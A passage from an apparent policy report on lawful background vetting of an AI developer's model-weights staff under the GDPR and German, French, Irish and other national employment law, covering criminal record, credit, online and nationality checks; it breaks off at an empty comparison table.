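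In a later case, on 13 May 2025, the AEPD fined Plataforma Cabanillas €100,000 for requesting criminal record certificates from potential employees before inviting them to an interview. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *PLATAFORMA CABANILLAS SA* lists only a breach of Article 5(1)(c), the principle of data minimisation, which allows a company to collect only the data it needs for its purpose. An employer that asks before the interview collects records from many people it will never hire. The same reasoning applies to less sensitive checks, so Velmont should run them only on the person it intends to offer the post to.

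Spanish law lets casinos require a clean criminal record from certain staff, but it has no comparable rule for people who guard the weights of a powerful AI model. A security officer may find this gap absurd, but a legislature has to close it. Legislators could debate and limit the checks casinos run, whereas an AI developer acting without a statute would decide alone which old convictions disqualify someone from a career.

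### Sensitive information that nobody asked for

Article 9 GDPR gives special protection to data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, and to data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. It also covers genetic data and biometric data that identify a person. To process any of this data, an employer needs both a ground under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9(2), and legitimate interests is not one of those exceptions. One exception covers duties and rights under employment law, but it depends on a law or collective agreement with safeguards. Another covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, which might include a candidate's own political blog but not a friend's photograph of her at a demonstration.

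Velmont could collect sensitive data without meaning to. The EDPB's draft, citing the Court of Justice, explains that data are sensitive if someone could infer protected facts from them, even if the inference is wrong and the company never intended to draw it. If a company collects data in a batch it cannot separate, one sensitive item makes the whole batch sensitive. A download of Marta's social media account would almost certainly be sensitive for this reason. Questions about relatives abroad could reveal her ethnic origin, and an unexplained gap in her career might turn out to be due to illness or a newborn child. Velmont should ask narrow questions and tell referees not to mention health or family. If irrelevant material arrives anyway, whoever receives it should delete it before the hiring manager sees the file.

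### National employment rules under Article 88

Some employers would prefer to rely on the national employment rules that Article 88 GDPR permits rather than on the general grounds. Those rules may come from a law or a collective agreement, including a works agreement. The Court of Justice set limits on them in *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer beim Hessischen Kultusministerium* (C-34/21, 2023).

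The case began when schools in the German state of Hesse live-streamed lessons during the pandemic. The education ministry thought it did not need the teachers' consent, because the state's data protection law allowed employers to process whatever data were necessary for employment. The teachers' staff council disagreed. According to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of EU clarifies notion of more specific rules*, the Court held that a national rule must have content specific to the field and distinct from the GDPR's general rules. It must also meet Article 88(2), which requires specific measures to protect workers' dignity, interests and rights, including on transparency, transfers within a corporate group and workplace monitoring. A rule that merely repeats the GDPR's necessity requirement does not qualify. If a national rule fails, the law firm Wiggin notes, the national court must still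 consider whether the rule can be a legal basis under another article of the GDPR.

This matters in Munich because the general clause in section 26 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act closely resembles the Hessian one. Section 26 had been the usual basis for hiring checks. Lawyers quoted in DataGuidance's *EU*, an undated survey of national rules, said that German regulators and courts had given no conclusive guidance on whether it also satisfies Article 10 for criminal records, though no high court had stopped employers from relying on it. After C-34/21, relying on the general clause is risky for both ordinary data and criminal records. For ordinary data, Velmont should record a ground under Article 6 alongside any national provision. The German courts' limits on what an employer may ask still apply.

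### What candidates must be told, and what to keep

When Velmont collects data from Marta herself, Article 13 GDPR requires it to tell her at that point who is responsible for the data, why it is collecting them and on what legal basis, which legitimate interest it is relying on, who will receive the data, whether they will be transferred outside the EU, how long Velmont will keep them, and what rights she has, including the right to object. When the data come from somebody else, such as a former employer, Article 14 also requires Velmont to tell her what types of data it obtained and from whom. It must do so within a month, or sooner if it contacts her or passes the data on before then.

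Velmont should tell shortlisted candidates about the check before it starts and give them a list of the questions and sources. Candidates can then withdraw before anything about them is recorded in a vetting file, or warn Velmont that an old employer holds a grudge. Telling them does little to weaken security, since a competent spy will expect a check anyway.

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but Velmont may not keep the data longer than the purpose of collecting it requires. Velmont can nearly always delete the contents of the file sooner than the result of the check.

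| Record | Candidate not hired | Engineer hired |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of passport and degree | Delete after verification | Delete after verification, unless another law requires a copy |
| Notes from referees | Delete once the deadline for a discrimination claim has passed | Delete after the decision and any challenge to it |
| Result, date and reviewer's name | The same deadline | Keep while the person has access, and for a limited period afterwards |
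| Irrelevant or sensitive material | Delete at once | Delete at once |

Czech lawyers quoted by DataGuidance often advise employers to look at the official criminal record extract but not store it. This also works well for other documents. If the AI Office later wants proof that Velmont carried out its checks, a dated result will usually be enough, and keeping only that would make a leak of the archive much less harmful.

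### Screening firms and a US parent

Many employers hire a specialist firm to carry out background checks. If the firm only follows Velmont's instructions, it is a processor under the GDPR, and Velmont remains responsible for the legality of the check. Article 28 GDPR requires a contract that covers confidentiality, security, subcontractors, deletion and audits. A firm that decides for itself what to look for, or searches a database that it runs for its own purposes, is probably a controller and needs its own legal basis. Velmont should therefore remove any check in the firm's standard package that Velmont's own assessment does not cover. It should also not let a score determine the outcome. In a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision, which Article 22 GDPR restricts, if the recipient relies heavily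 on the score.

Velmont is a European company, but several Signatories have American parents, whose security teams may want to see the background-check files. A parent is a separate company, so the subsidiary needs a legal basis for sharing the data with it as well as for collecting them. The EDPB's draft accepts that a group may have a legitimate interest in sharing employees' data for internal administration, subject to the same tests of necessity and balance. The parent rarely needs more than the result of the check, and may not need even that if managers in Europe decide who gets access.

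Sending the data to the United States also requires a transfer mechanism, and letting a colleague there open the file remotely counts as sending it. The employer can rely on the EU–US Data Privacy Framework if the parent has certified under it for personnel data, or on the Commission's standard contractual clauses together with an assessment of US law and practice. Neither mechanism makes an unlawful check lawful. A US statute or government contract that requires vetting cannot do so either, because under Article 6(3) GDPR the legal obligation must come from EU or Member State law.

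### When an impact assessment is needed

Article 35 GDPR names some kinds of processing as risky enough to require an impact assessment, including large-scale use of sensitive or criminal-offence data, but 30 people is hardly large scale. For other cases, EDPB-endorsed guidelines list nine signs of high risk and advise an assessment in most cases where two are present. Vetting at Velmont shows at least three. It evaluates people, it can shut someone out of a job, and it concerns workers, whom the guidelines treat as vulnerable because they have less power than their employer. Velmont should do the assessment before its first check.

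The impact assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and what Velmont will do about them. Where appropriate, Velmont must also seek the views of staff or their representatives. If a high risk remains after these precautions, it must consult the data protection authority before going ahead. But an impact assessment cannot replace a missing legal basis. Hogan Lovells points out that assessing the use of criminal records could be pointless if no law authorises that use.

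### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks between the institutions can start only after the European Parliament has settled its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. That may take some time, as the privacy campaign group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments from members of the Parliament in its *Ranking* (2026). The current rules apply until the institutions agree on a text and it takes effect.

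The most disputed parts of the package would barely affect vetting. The member states rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, but a file with Marta's name on it would be personal data under either definition. New rules on using data to train AI models are also irrelevant to vetting. The Council's text would, however, allow some use of sensitive data for biometric verification, which could matter if Velmont wanted engineers to unlock the weights with a fingerprint.

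Changes to workers' rights over their own data would matter more. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could refuse an access request if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. A rejected candidate usually wants to see the vetting file to challenge the rejection, and an employer might call that an abuse. A European Trade Union Institute study, cited in Turki's report in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work. The Commission also proposed to relax the duty to inform people who can be assumed to know the facts already, and to replace the national lists of processing that requires an impact assessment with a single EU list. If that list included employee vetting, Velmont would no longer need to count warning signs to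 decide whether an assessment was required. The Commission proposed no change to Article 10, so Velmont would still need an authorising law before asking anyone for a criminal record.

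## Choosing checks that fit the risk

How much Velmont can learn from a background check depends on how often insiders are already dangerous when they apply and how well the check works against someone who is trying to evade it.

### What screening can detect

In 2013, the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), then the UK government's adviser on protective security, published a study of about 120 British insider cases. In 76% of them, the insider had joined with no plan to do harm and later decided to misuse their access. In only 6% had the insider taken the job in order to misuse that access, so even a perfect test for infiltrators would have prevented just those cases.

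American evidence on timing also suggests that hiring is the wrong moment to catch most insiders. According to Dark Reading's *Data Security* (2013), more than 70% of intellectual property thefts happened within 30 days of the employee announcing their resignation. The Software Engineering Institute (2013) at Carnegie Mellon University studied insiders who stole intellectual property for foreign governments or companies. Its five general recommendations, none of which concerns hiring, were an exit procedure, monitoring of what leaves the network, physical security, least-privilege access and monitoring of communications with competitors.

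Some people who later turn against their employer might already show warning signs when they apply, and employers often give this as a reason for checking criminal records. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), a joint project of the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage in American critical infrastructure and found that 30% of the saboteurs had been arrested before. The arrests were for violence (18%), alcohol or drugs (11%), and theft unrelated to financial fraud (11%), so some people had been arrested for more than one kind of offence. A reader commenting on Schneier's blog post about the study, *Insider Threats* (2005), objected that an arrest is not a conviction and asked how many of the saboteurs had been convicted.

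The lack of a comparison with honest employees is a bigger problem. In a national survey of young Americans, about 30% had been arrested by age 23, much the same share as among the saboteurs. Arrest records might therefore have done little to distinguish the saboteurs from their colleagues.

Both studies also cover only insiders who were caught. A skilled spy is less likely to be caught than an angry technician, so the 6% figure may understate infiltration. The cases also vary widely. CPNI's *Insider Misuse of IT Systems* groups most IT cases into helping outsiders break into networks, removing sensitive information, illegal lookups and process corruption, sabotage, and fraud. A clerk who sells customer records has little in common with an engineer who copies a model for a foreign state. Even for infrastructure, DHS's *Risks to US Critical Infrastructure from Insider Threat* (2013) noted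 a lack of detailed and reliable data, and AI developers have had too few public cases for a study of this kind. These developers probably attract more interest from foreign intelligence services than the average employer in these samples, which makes infiltration a larger part of their risk.

Infiltrators sent by a state are the hardest insiders to detect. *AI Security Priorities* by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), based on the views of more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, lists enhanced background checks as a priority, but not as one of its top ten. It warns that ordinary checks and identity verification may not stop people who work for a state. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats thorough vetting that flags few people as some evidence that a developer's staff are safe. Ineffective vetting would also flag few people, however,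 and the paper adds that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate foreign agents.

False alarms limit what Velmont can conclude from a flag. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is an infiltrator, and a check flags half of all infiltrators and 5% of honest applicants. Among 1,000 applicants, it would flag about 50 honest people and, half the time, the one infiltrator, so about 99% of the people it flagged would be honest. Velmont should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask the applicant a question, not to reject them.

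### Identity and right to work

An employer that doesn't verify a candidate's identity may run every other check on the wrong person. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security-training company, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a remote software engineer. He had used a stolen American identity and a photograph altered with AI, and had passed four video interviews. The background check came back clean because the identity belonged to a real person with a clean history. KnowBe4 discovered the deception after his work laptop began loading malware.

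The practice is widespread. In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Koreans get remote jobs at more than 300 companies. She kept the companies' laptops in her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. Google's threat intelligence team reported in April 2025 that one North Korean worker used at least 12 false identities in Europe and the United States, some of them to vouch for others. Many of these workers mainly want the wages, but an impostor with access to a model's weights could do far more harm.

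Velmont can make this fraud much harder by meeting every new engineer in person. At the meeting, someone from the company should compare the engineer's face with the photo on a passport or identity card, then hand over the laptop and security key. This check intrudes less than a face-scanning service, which may process biometric data. It should happen before the company pays for a background check.

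The meeting forces an adversary to send someone who can do the job and is willing to appear in Munich, which is much more expensive than renting a stolen identity. It will not stop a state that issues a real passport in a false name or recruits someone who can apply under their own name.

EU law already requires employers to ask non-EU nationals for a residence permit before they start work. Velmont should ask every recruit for proof of the right to work, because asking only those with foreign-sounding names would be discriminatory.

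### Qualifications and past employers

Checking qualifications and past employers can expose an invented career or a job the applicant left out, perhaps because it ended in a dispute over confidential files. Confirming a degree intrudes very little on the applicant's privacy, but talking to a former manager intrudes more because the manager may volunteer opinions, rumours or medical details.

Velmont should look up the university's or employer's contact details itself, since a fraudulent applicant can supply an accomplice's phone number. It should ask a former employer to confirm only the dates of employment and the job title, plus any specific fact that Marta's application leaves unclear. A real engineer working for an intelligence service will pass these checks, because the career is genuine.

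A less intrusive check will often do. According to guidance from Hamburg's data protection authority, *Applicant Data Protection and Recruiting in Focus* (HmbBfDI, 2024), interviews, assessment centres, qualifications and job references should normally be enough to get to know an applicant. An employer can also ask a researcher to talk through a paper she wrote or code she published. This tests her skill better than a copy of her degree does, but it doesn't rule out an impostor using a skilled researcher's name.

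### Criminal records and credit

A criminal record check is meant to reveal earlier dishonesty or violence. A conviction for selling an employer's secrets would matter for a job with access to model weights, but a conviction for possessing cannabis 15 years ago would not. An intelligence service can easily defeat the check by choosing someone without a record. The check is also highly intrusive, and Article 10 GDPR would require Velmont to have a law authorising it. The law firm Taylor Wessing advised in 2026 that most European jurisdictions allow such requests only where the role strictly requires them, and that blanket checks are typically unlawful.

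Velmont's two-person rule for exports reduces the same risk without background checks, and it works equally well against a thief with no convictions.

A credit check looks for debts that might make someone open to a bribe. It would miss a greedy, well-paid engineer or an infiltrator whose sponsor pays the bills, and it would flag people whose debts come from a divorce, an illness or a relative's failed business. Velmont should not run credit checks for any of the 30 posts. If it worries about staff under financial pressure, it can offer confidential advice or a salary advance, and make sure that nobody automatically loses access for asking for help.

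### Searching for an applicant online

An online search costs almost nothing, so it is the check a curious manager is most likely to run without permission. A ruling by Germany's Federal Labour Court on 5 June 2025 (8 AZR 117/24) shows what can go wrong.

A state university advertised a temporary post for a lawyer, whose duties included advising its office for discrimination complaints. It invited three candidates to interview, including a self-employed lawyer. A member of the interview committee recognised his name, and a Google search then led to a Wikipedia entry about criminal proceedings against him. A court had convicted him of fraud and given him a suspended sentence for making sham job applications to claim compensation for discrimination, but the judgment was not yet final. According to GÖRG's *Background checks during the application process* (2025), the university recorded this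 in its selection notes and rejected him without telling him what it had found. Reed Smith, another law firm, notes that the Federal Court of Justice later overturned the conviction.

The lawyer sued, and in April 2024 the Higher Labour Court in Düsseldorf held that the search itself was lawful. He had applied for a job, and the German constitution obliges public employers to assess whether applicants are suitable. The university also had a specific reason to search, because his name was familiar. The court did not decide whether an employer may routinely search for information about applicants without such a reason. But it found that the university had breached Article 14 GDPR by not telling him that it had collected data about criminal proceedings, and it awarded him €1,000.

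He appealed for at least €4,000 more and for a declaration that the university was liable for all his other losses. The Federal Labour Court refused both. HÄRTING's *Google applicant search 2.0* explains that GDPR damages compensate rather than punish, so several breaches in the same use of data do not increase the sum. To claim for the lost job, he would have had to prove that he was the best candidate and that a flawless procedure would have given him the post. He could not, because the university had justified doubts about his suitability when it decided.

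Lawyers disagree about whether the Federal Labour Court also approved the search. Less than two weeks after the judgment, GÖRG reported that the court had expressly affirmed the lower court's decision, and HÄRTING believes that both courts allow such searches in principle. But according to Orrick's *Navigating Employee Privacy* (2025), published four months after the ruling, the Federal Labour Court found that the university had no valid legal basis under Articles 6 and 10 for collecting data about the criminal proceedings. The €1,000 award does not show which reading is right, because an additional breach would not have increased it.

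Velmont should plan for the stricter reading. As a private company, it cannot rely on a public employer's constitutional duty, which was central to the lower court's reasoning. The damages were small, but a regulator could also fine a company that searched for every applicant.

Where a search is allowed, the choice of site matters. HmbBfDI does not rule out internet research, but it forbids using private networks such as Facebook for background checks. GDD's *Datenschutz im Bewerbungsverfahren* (2025), a guide from a German data protection association, says that looking at an applicant's LinkedIn profile is generally unproblematic, because people use that network mainly for work. A platform such as X is harder to classify, because people use it for both work and private purposes.

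HmbBfDI also points out that information found by accident, such as a pregnancy, often counts against an applicant who never learns that it was found. Velmont should therefore ban searches by the hiring panel. If something in Marta's application seems inconsistent, one trained person outside the panel can check professional sources, pass on only what is relevant to that doubt, and show her the result before anyone makes a decision. In the university case, showing the applicant the result would have let him explain that his conviction was not final.

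An online search adds little security. A spy can easily maintain a dull, consistent profile, and the search may confuse an honest engineer with a criminal of the same name. Asking Marta for links to her papers and code is less intrusive and usually more informative.

### Outside interests

Velmont can screen for conflicts of interest like Linwei Ding's by asking whether an applicant has another job, a directorship, a significant shareholding or an agreement to work for a competitor. It can check the answers against public company registers, which reveal little about anyone's private life.

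Asking applicants about conflicts of interest has some value, even though they can lie and registers do not show secret promises or a company held in a cousin's name. The question makes honest applicants think about conflicts and gives Velmont grounds to act if it later discovers a deliberate lie. Velmont should repeat the question every year and ask staff to report changes in between, since new conflicts can arise after hiring.

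In Germany, this benefit depends on asking a lawful question because, as GDD explains, an applicant is legally allowed to lie when the employer has no right to ask. If Velmont asks Marta about all her investments, it may be unable to hold a false answer against her. A question about paid work for other AI developers is much easier to defend.

GDD also advises German employers against using legitimate interests to collect facts about applicants that they don't need to judge suitability. Whichever legal basis Velmont cites, it should write each post's security duties into the job description and ask only questions that relate to those duties.

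### Nationality and foreign ties

Foreign intelligence services recruit people inside technology companies, sometimes by threatening relatives in their home countries. Some security officers would therefore refuse access to citizens of certain countries. EU law restricts this differently depending on whom the employer excludes.

The EU treaties forbid discrimination by nationality against workers from other Member States, and in *Angonese* (2000) the Court of Justice applied that ban to a private bank. The treaties allow exceptions for public security, but Velmont would struggle to use one against every citizen of a Member State such as Hungary.

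EU law gives non-EU nationals less protection than EU citizens. The free-movement rules do not cover most of them, and the EU directive against racial and ethnic discrimination expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a lender had demanded extra identification from customers born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The Court of Justice held that this was not ethnic discrimination, because a person's country of birth is not enough by itself to establish ethnic origin.

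Velmont still may not freely exclude people with non-EU passports. Many non-EU citizens have a separate right to equal treatment, including long-term residents in most Member States and family members of EU citizens who have moved between Member States. French and Irish employment law also prohibit discrimination by nationality. If Velmont applied extra checks to German citizens with Chinese names, it would be selecting by ethnic origin, which the directive forbids everywhere in the EU.

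Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that risk-based vetting would let American AI developers keep recruiting the world's best researchers while protecting national security. Velmont could apply the same idea by asking every candidate for the 30 posts, whatever their passport, these questions:

- Do you currently work for, receive money from or owe a duty to any government, or to a company or research programme that a government controls?
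- Has anyone ever pressed you to hand over an employer's confidential information?
- Is there anything that could expose you to such pressure and that you would like us to know about?

The last question should be voluntary, because the answer may contain sensitive data. Velmont should not ask for a list of family members or about past military service, which many countries make compulsory.

A spy will answer no to all three questions, and Velmont has no lawful way to check the answers against intelligence files. But a nationality filter would also miss a spy with a German passport and would exclude many honest researchers, which weakens the objection that ignoring citizenship throws away useful information. The questions are most useful for honest people under pressure, who may ask for help if they trust that doing so won't end their careers. Velmont could then move them to work without weight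 access until the threat has passed, or make sure they never approve exports.

### Checks for three roles at Velmont

Of the 30 people on Velmont's list, 23 are researchers and engineers who work with the weights, and seven administer logins, keys and backups. Both groups need equally strict checks. The Code does not call for vetting office staff, so checks on them serve only ordinary hiring purposes.

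| Check | Weights engineer | Access administrator | Office staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and right to work | In person, before any access | In person, before any access | Before the first working day |
| Qualifications | Required degree, or equivalent published work | Certificates that the post requires | Only if the post requires them |
| Past employers | Dates and job titles for five years | Dates and job titles for five years | References that the candidate offers |
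| Criminal record | None, unless a national law authorises it | None, unless a national law authorises it | None |
| Credit | None | None | None |
| Online search | Professional sources, for a specific doubt | Professional sources, for a specific doubt | None |
| Outside interests | At hiring, yearly and on any change | The same, plus interests in security suppliers | Second jobs that conflict with the post |
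| Ties to governments | The three standard questions | The three standard questions | None |

Velmont should finish these checks before giving a new recruit access. An office worker who moves into one of the 30 posts goes through that post's checks at the time of the move. For a researcher who has worked there for eight years, Velmont can skip checking his degree and former employers, since it has seen his work. It should still ask about outside interests and ties to governments, which may have changed since he joined.

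## Adapting the checks to each country

Suppose Velmont is filling three of its six training-cluster posts at once, with Marta in Munich, Hugo in Paris and Aoife in Dublin. All three will have the same access to the same weights, but national law prevents Velmont from running the same criminal-record checks on them and changes how it must carry out most of the other checks.

The law of the country where the person will work usually applies. The EU's Rome I Regulation lets an employer and an employee choose another country's law for their contract, but the employee keeps the mandatory protections of the place where they habitually work. Velmont therefore gains little by choosing Irish law in every contract. If an engineer on the Munich team works from her home in Warsaw, Velmont should assume that the Polish limits apply to her.

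### Germany

German courts let an employer ask a job applicant a question only if the employer has a legitimate, job-related interest in the answer and the applicant's interest in privacy does not outweigh it.

In *6 AZR 339/11* (2012), Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) applied this test to an engineer who had taken a job as a schoolteacher. Before hiring him, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia had him sign a form declaring that nobody was investigating him for a crime or had done so in the past three years. He added nothing to it. Some weeks after he started, an anonymous letter accused him of child abuse. Prosecutors then sent the state a list of five closed investigations into other matters, including trespass and bodily harm, and the state dismissed him for hiding them.

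The Bundesarbeitsgericht held that the dismissal was void because the state had no right to ask about closed investigations in such general terms. Under section 53 of the Federal Central Criminal Register Act, people may say they have no convictions if theirs are too minor or too old to appear on an ordinary certificate of conduct. Closed investigations never enter the register, so the court reasoned that applicants must be even freer not to disclose them. A private company like Velmont, which has no constitutional duty to assess applicants, would find it even harder to justify the question.

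An employer may, however, ask about convictions as far as the type of post requires it, according to the headnotes of a 1999 judgment reproduced in course notes from Universität Göttingen. For Marta's post, Velmont could make a good case for asking about theft of trade secrets, espionage, computer crime and bribery, but not about drink-driving. It also could not expect her to mention convictions that have been erased from the register. The Bundesarbeitsgericht held in *2 AZR 1071/12* (2014) that even an applicant to the prison service could leave those out when asked a general question about previous convictions.

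The courts also accept narrowly worded questions about pending proceedings if the proceedings could cast doubt on the applicant's suitability. Juraexamen.info, a website for German law students, describes a ruling on an applicant for a traineeship in warehouse logistics. The employer had asked about investigations of any kind. The court considered this question too broad, so the applicant was free to lie.

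Velmont might prefer a German certificate of conduct (*Führungszeugnis*) to Marta's word. The Federal Office of Justice issues the certificate, but Marta would have to order it herself. It leaves out some minor sentences, such as a single fine of up to 90 days' income, but otherwise lists convictions, even those irrelevant to the job. An employer who demands it therefore learns more than it could lawfully ask. IWW's undated checklist, *Anfechtung des Arbeitsvertrags*, lists the certificate among the things employers may not request, except in public service and security firms. According to the same checklist, employers may ask about an applicant's finances only for positions of trust, but they may ask about non-compete agreements. That question would be useful to Velmont because many AI researchers come from competitors.

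An employer also needs an authorising law under Article 10 GDPR to ask even a narrow question about convictions. *GDPR Guide to National Implementation*, an undated law-firm survey by Hickman and Gabel, lists Germany, Cyprus, Greece and Romania as countries that impose no specific rules on criminal data. Without such rules, Article 10 bars private employers from using the data, so they are not free to ask.

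The general clause in section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act was the usual candidate for such a law. After the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on the almost identical clause in Hesse, GDD assumes that the relevant part of section 26 breaches EU law. It relies instead on Article 6(1)(b) GDPR, the contract ground, because an applicant asks the employer to consider her for a contract. GDD expects this to change little for ordinary data, as both provisions depend on whether the employer needs the information. But Article 6(1)(b) contains no safeguards for conviction data, so it can't replace section 26 under Article 10. Section 26(3), which GDD considers still valid, covers sensitive data such as health and religion, but not convictions.

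German labour law would therefore probably allow Velmont to ask Marta about relevant convictions, but EU privacy law may forbid Velmont to use her answer. A statute could end the uncertainty, but a draft employee data act was not yet in force in August 2026, according to *Employee Data Protection (Beschäftigtendatenschutz)*, a glossary entry from the personnel-software company Leapsome.

GDD considers even a standard questionnaire unlawful if it asks about qualifications and career in general, without reference to the post. A question about foreign languages or a driving licence also needs a link to the work. GDD infers from the GDPR's fairness principle that employers should normally get information from the applicant, so Velmont should ask Marta for her employment certificates before it calls anyone. BayLDA's *Verarbeitung von Beschäftigtendaten* (2025), a presentation by the authority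 that supervises private companies in Bavaria, confirms that applicants count as employees under the federal act, so Marta has these protections before she signs a contract.

### France

Four articles of the French Labour Code govern the checks on Hugo:

- **L1121-1** forbids restrictions on people's rights and freedoms unless the nature of the task justifies them and they are proportionate to their aim.
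- **L1221-6** limits questions to two purposes, assessing the candidate's capacity to do the job and measuring professional aptitude. The information must have a direct and necessary link with one of them, and the candidate must answer such questions in good faith.
- **L1221-8** requires the employer to tell candidates in advance which recruitment methods it will use. The methods must be relevant, and the results are confidential.
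- **L1221-9** forbids collecting personal information about a candidate by any means that the employer has not told them about beforehand.

Preventing theft is not one of the two purposes in L1221-6, so Velmont has to present trustworthiness with secrets as part of Hugo's ability to do this job. That argument is more convincing if the job advertisement already mentions this requirement. Hugo's debts have no direct link with running a training cluster, so a credit check would fail this test.

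In its *Guide Recrutement* (2023), a handbook for recruiters, the French data protection authority (CNIL) interprets the link with the job strictly. An employer may not ask where a candidate lives unless the post involves on-call duty. Velmont may ask Hugo, because its cluster engineers are each on call one week in six, but it may not ask a researcher who only works office hours. The handbook also rules out questions about a candidate's parents, siblings or political opinions. A security officer who asked for a list of Hugo's relatives abroad would therefore break French privacy rules as well as risk discrimination. L1221-9 also prohibits searching for information about a candidate online without telling them, even if the findings relate to the job.

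France divides criminal records into three extracts, called bulletins. The first contains everything, and only judges and prisons can see it. The second leaves out some convictions, and only public authorities and private bodies named in a specific law can obtain it. The third, which Hugo can order himself, contains the most serious convictions, mainly unsuspended prison sentences of more than two years, plus some current disqualifications.

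CNIL's general position is that an employer may not use information from a criminal record unless a specific law provides for it. It treats even a blank record as conviction data, as the Spanish regulator did in the Amazon case. However, a recruiter may look at the paper copy of the third bulletin if the post makes it necessary and the employer can justify this under the Labour Code. The recruiter may not accept the bulletin by email, copy it, keep it or write down what it contains, and may record only that the check took place. The employer may reject the candidate only if a conviction is incompatible with the job.

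This opening would be of little use to Velmont. If it turned Hugo down because of a conviction, it would need to explain the decision in any later dispute but could not have kept a record of the reason. The check also reveals little about international staff because, according to CNIL, the national record includes only convictions by French courts. A researcher who has just arrived from Toronto or Shenzhen would normally have nothing on it.

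### Ireland

Irish law has no counterpart to France's Article L1221-6 and no doctrine like the German right to lie, so the GDPR and equality law govern most questions to Aoife, though criminal records have their own rules.

Section 55 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 is the kind of authorising law that Article 10 requires. With suitable safeguards, it allows the use of conviction data in several situations. One is where the person explicitly consents, but consent is unreliable here because Aoife could hardly refuse. Another is where the use is necessary and proportionate for a contract, or for steps the person requests before entering one. A third is where it is necessary to prevent loss of or damage to property. Velmont could argue that the weights are property, but it would have to show that asking every recruit about convictions is necessary to prevent the loss of the weights. The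 contract ground is probably its best option, but only for a few relevant offences.

Velmont could not easily verify the answer. Under section 4 of the same Act, an employer commits an offence if it requires an applicant, employee or contractor to request their own data or to hand over the results of an earlier request. Without this ban, Aoife might have to hand over a full police record, perhaps including incidents that never reached a court. The ban applies to requirements, so a candidate might still offer her file unprompted. Velmont should decline it, because once one candidate offers a file, the others will feel that they must too.

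Velmont can't use official vetting either, even if it would like more certainty. The Irish police vet people under the National Vetting Bureau Acts 2012 to 2016, which cover work with children and vulnerable adults but not guarding model weights.

Under Ireland's Criminal Justice (Spent Convictions and Certain Disclosures) Act 2016, many minor convictions become spent after seven years, and people need not disclose them for most jobs. The Act excludes sexual offences and prison sentences of more than 12 months. It generally covers only one conviction per person, except for certain motoring and public-order offences. When Velmont asks Aoife about convictions, it should tell her that she can leave out spent ones, since few applicants will know the rules.

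### Five other EU countries

**The Netherlands** comes closest to meeting both security and privacy needs. An applicant asks Justis, the justice ministry's screening agency, for a certificate of conduct (VOG). The employer specifies the risks of the job, such as handling confidential information. Justis checks the person's record against those risks, normally over the past four years, and issues or refuses the certificate. The employer learns nothing about individual offences, though a refusal reveals that the record contains something relevant. An old or irrelevant conviction should not keep anyone from getting the job.

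**Spain** is much stricter. As the Amazon decision showed, a private employer generally needs a statute that authorises the check for that kind of work, and the candidate's consent is not a substitute. Spanish labour law also treats discriminatory requests for personal data during recruitment as a very serious infringement, so asking about a candidate's origins or opinions could bring a labour penalty as well as a privacy fine.

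In **Italy**, Article 8 of the 1970 Workers' Statute bans employers from investigating a worker's political, religious or trade union opinions, or any fact irrelevant to the worker's professional aptitude. The ban applies both before and during employment, even if the employer uses a detective or screening firm. Breaking the ban is a criminal offence. The Italian Privacy Code allows employers to use conviction data within limits set by laws, regulations or collective agreements, so Velmont would have to read its industry's agreement before asking about convictions.

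In **Poland**, Article 22¹ of the Labour Code lets an employer require an applicant's name, date of birth and contact details, as well as their education, qualifications and employment history if the post makes them necessary. Anything else needs a legal right or duty, or the applicant's consent, and consent is not enough for information about convictions. The employer may not penalise an applicant for refusing consent, so questions about outside interests are awkward before hiring. Velmont could instead put a duty to declare conflicts in the employment contract and ask for the declaration before giving the employee access to the weights.

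**Finland** has a separate statute on employee privacy, the Act on the Protection of Privacy in Working Life. Employers may handle only data directly necessary for the employment relationship, even if the employee consents to more. They must collect the data mainly from the person concerned and generally need consent to use other sources, such as a former manager or an online search. But Finnish law is more permissive than most on credit checks. It lists posts of special trust for which an employer may check the selected candidate's credit data, including some with access to important trade secrets. An employer might therefore be able to check an engineer's credit data even when it cannot check her criminal record.

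### The United Kingdom and Switzerland

AI developers also employ many researchers outside the EU, notably in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and in Zurich. In England and Wales, an employer may ask for a basic check from the Disclosure and Barring Service for any post. The certificate lists unspent convictions, but the employer still needs a condition under the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 and a reason connected with the job. As in Ireland, forcing someone to request their own police file is an offence. In Switzerland, Article 328b of the Code of Obligations limits an employer to data that concerns the person's suitability for the job or is needed to perform the contract. Candidates can order a private extract from the criminal register, and an employer may ask for it if the post justifies it. A Swiss employer can sometimes also request an extract from the debt register,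 mainly for posts that involve handling money. A Signatory with teams in London and Munich could therefore have criminal record certificates for only the London staff on its access list.

### The same post in ten countries

The table applies to a private employer hiring a weights engineer for a post that no special law covers. "Conditional" means that the employer must meet the stated condition as well as the GDPR or its local equivalent. "Barred" means that there is no lawful route a careful employer could rely on. Every country allows checks of identity and the right to work, so the table leaves them out.

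| Country | Required degree and career history | Contact with past employers | Convictions | Debts or credit | Search of professional websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
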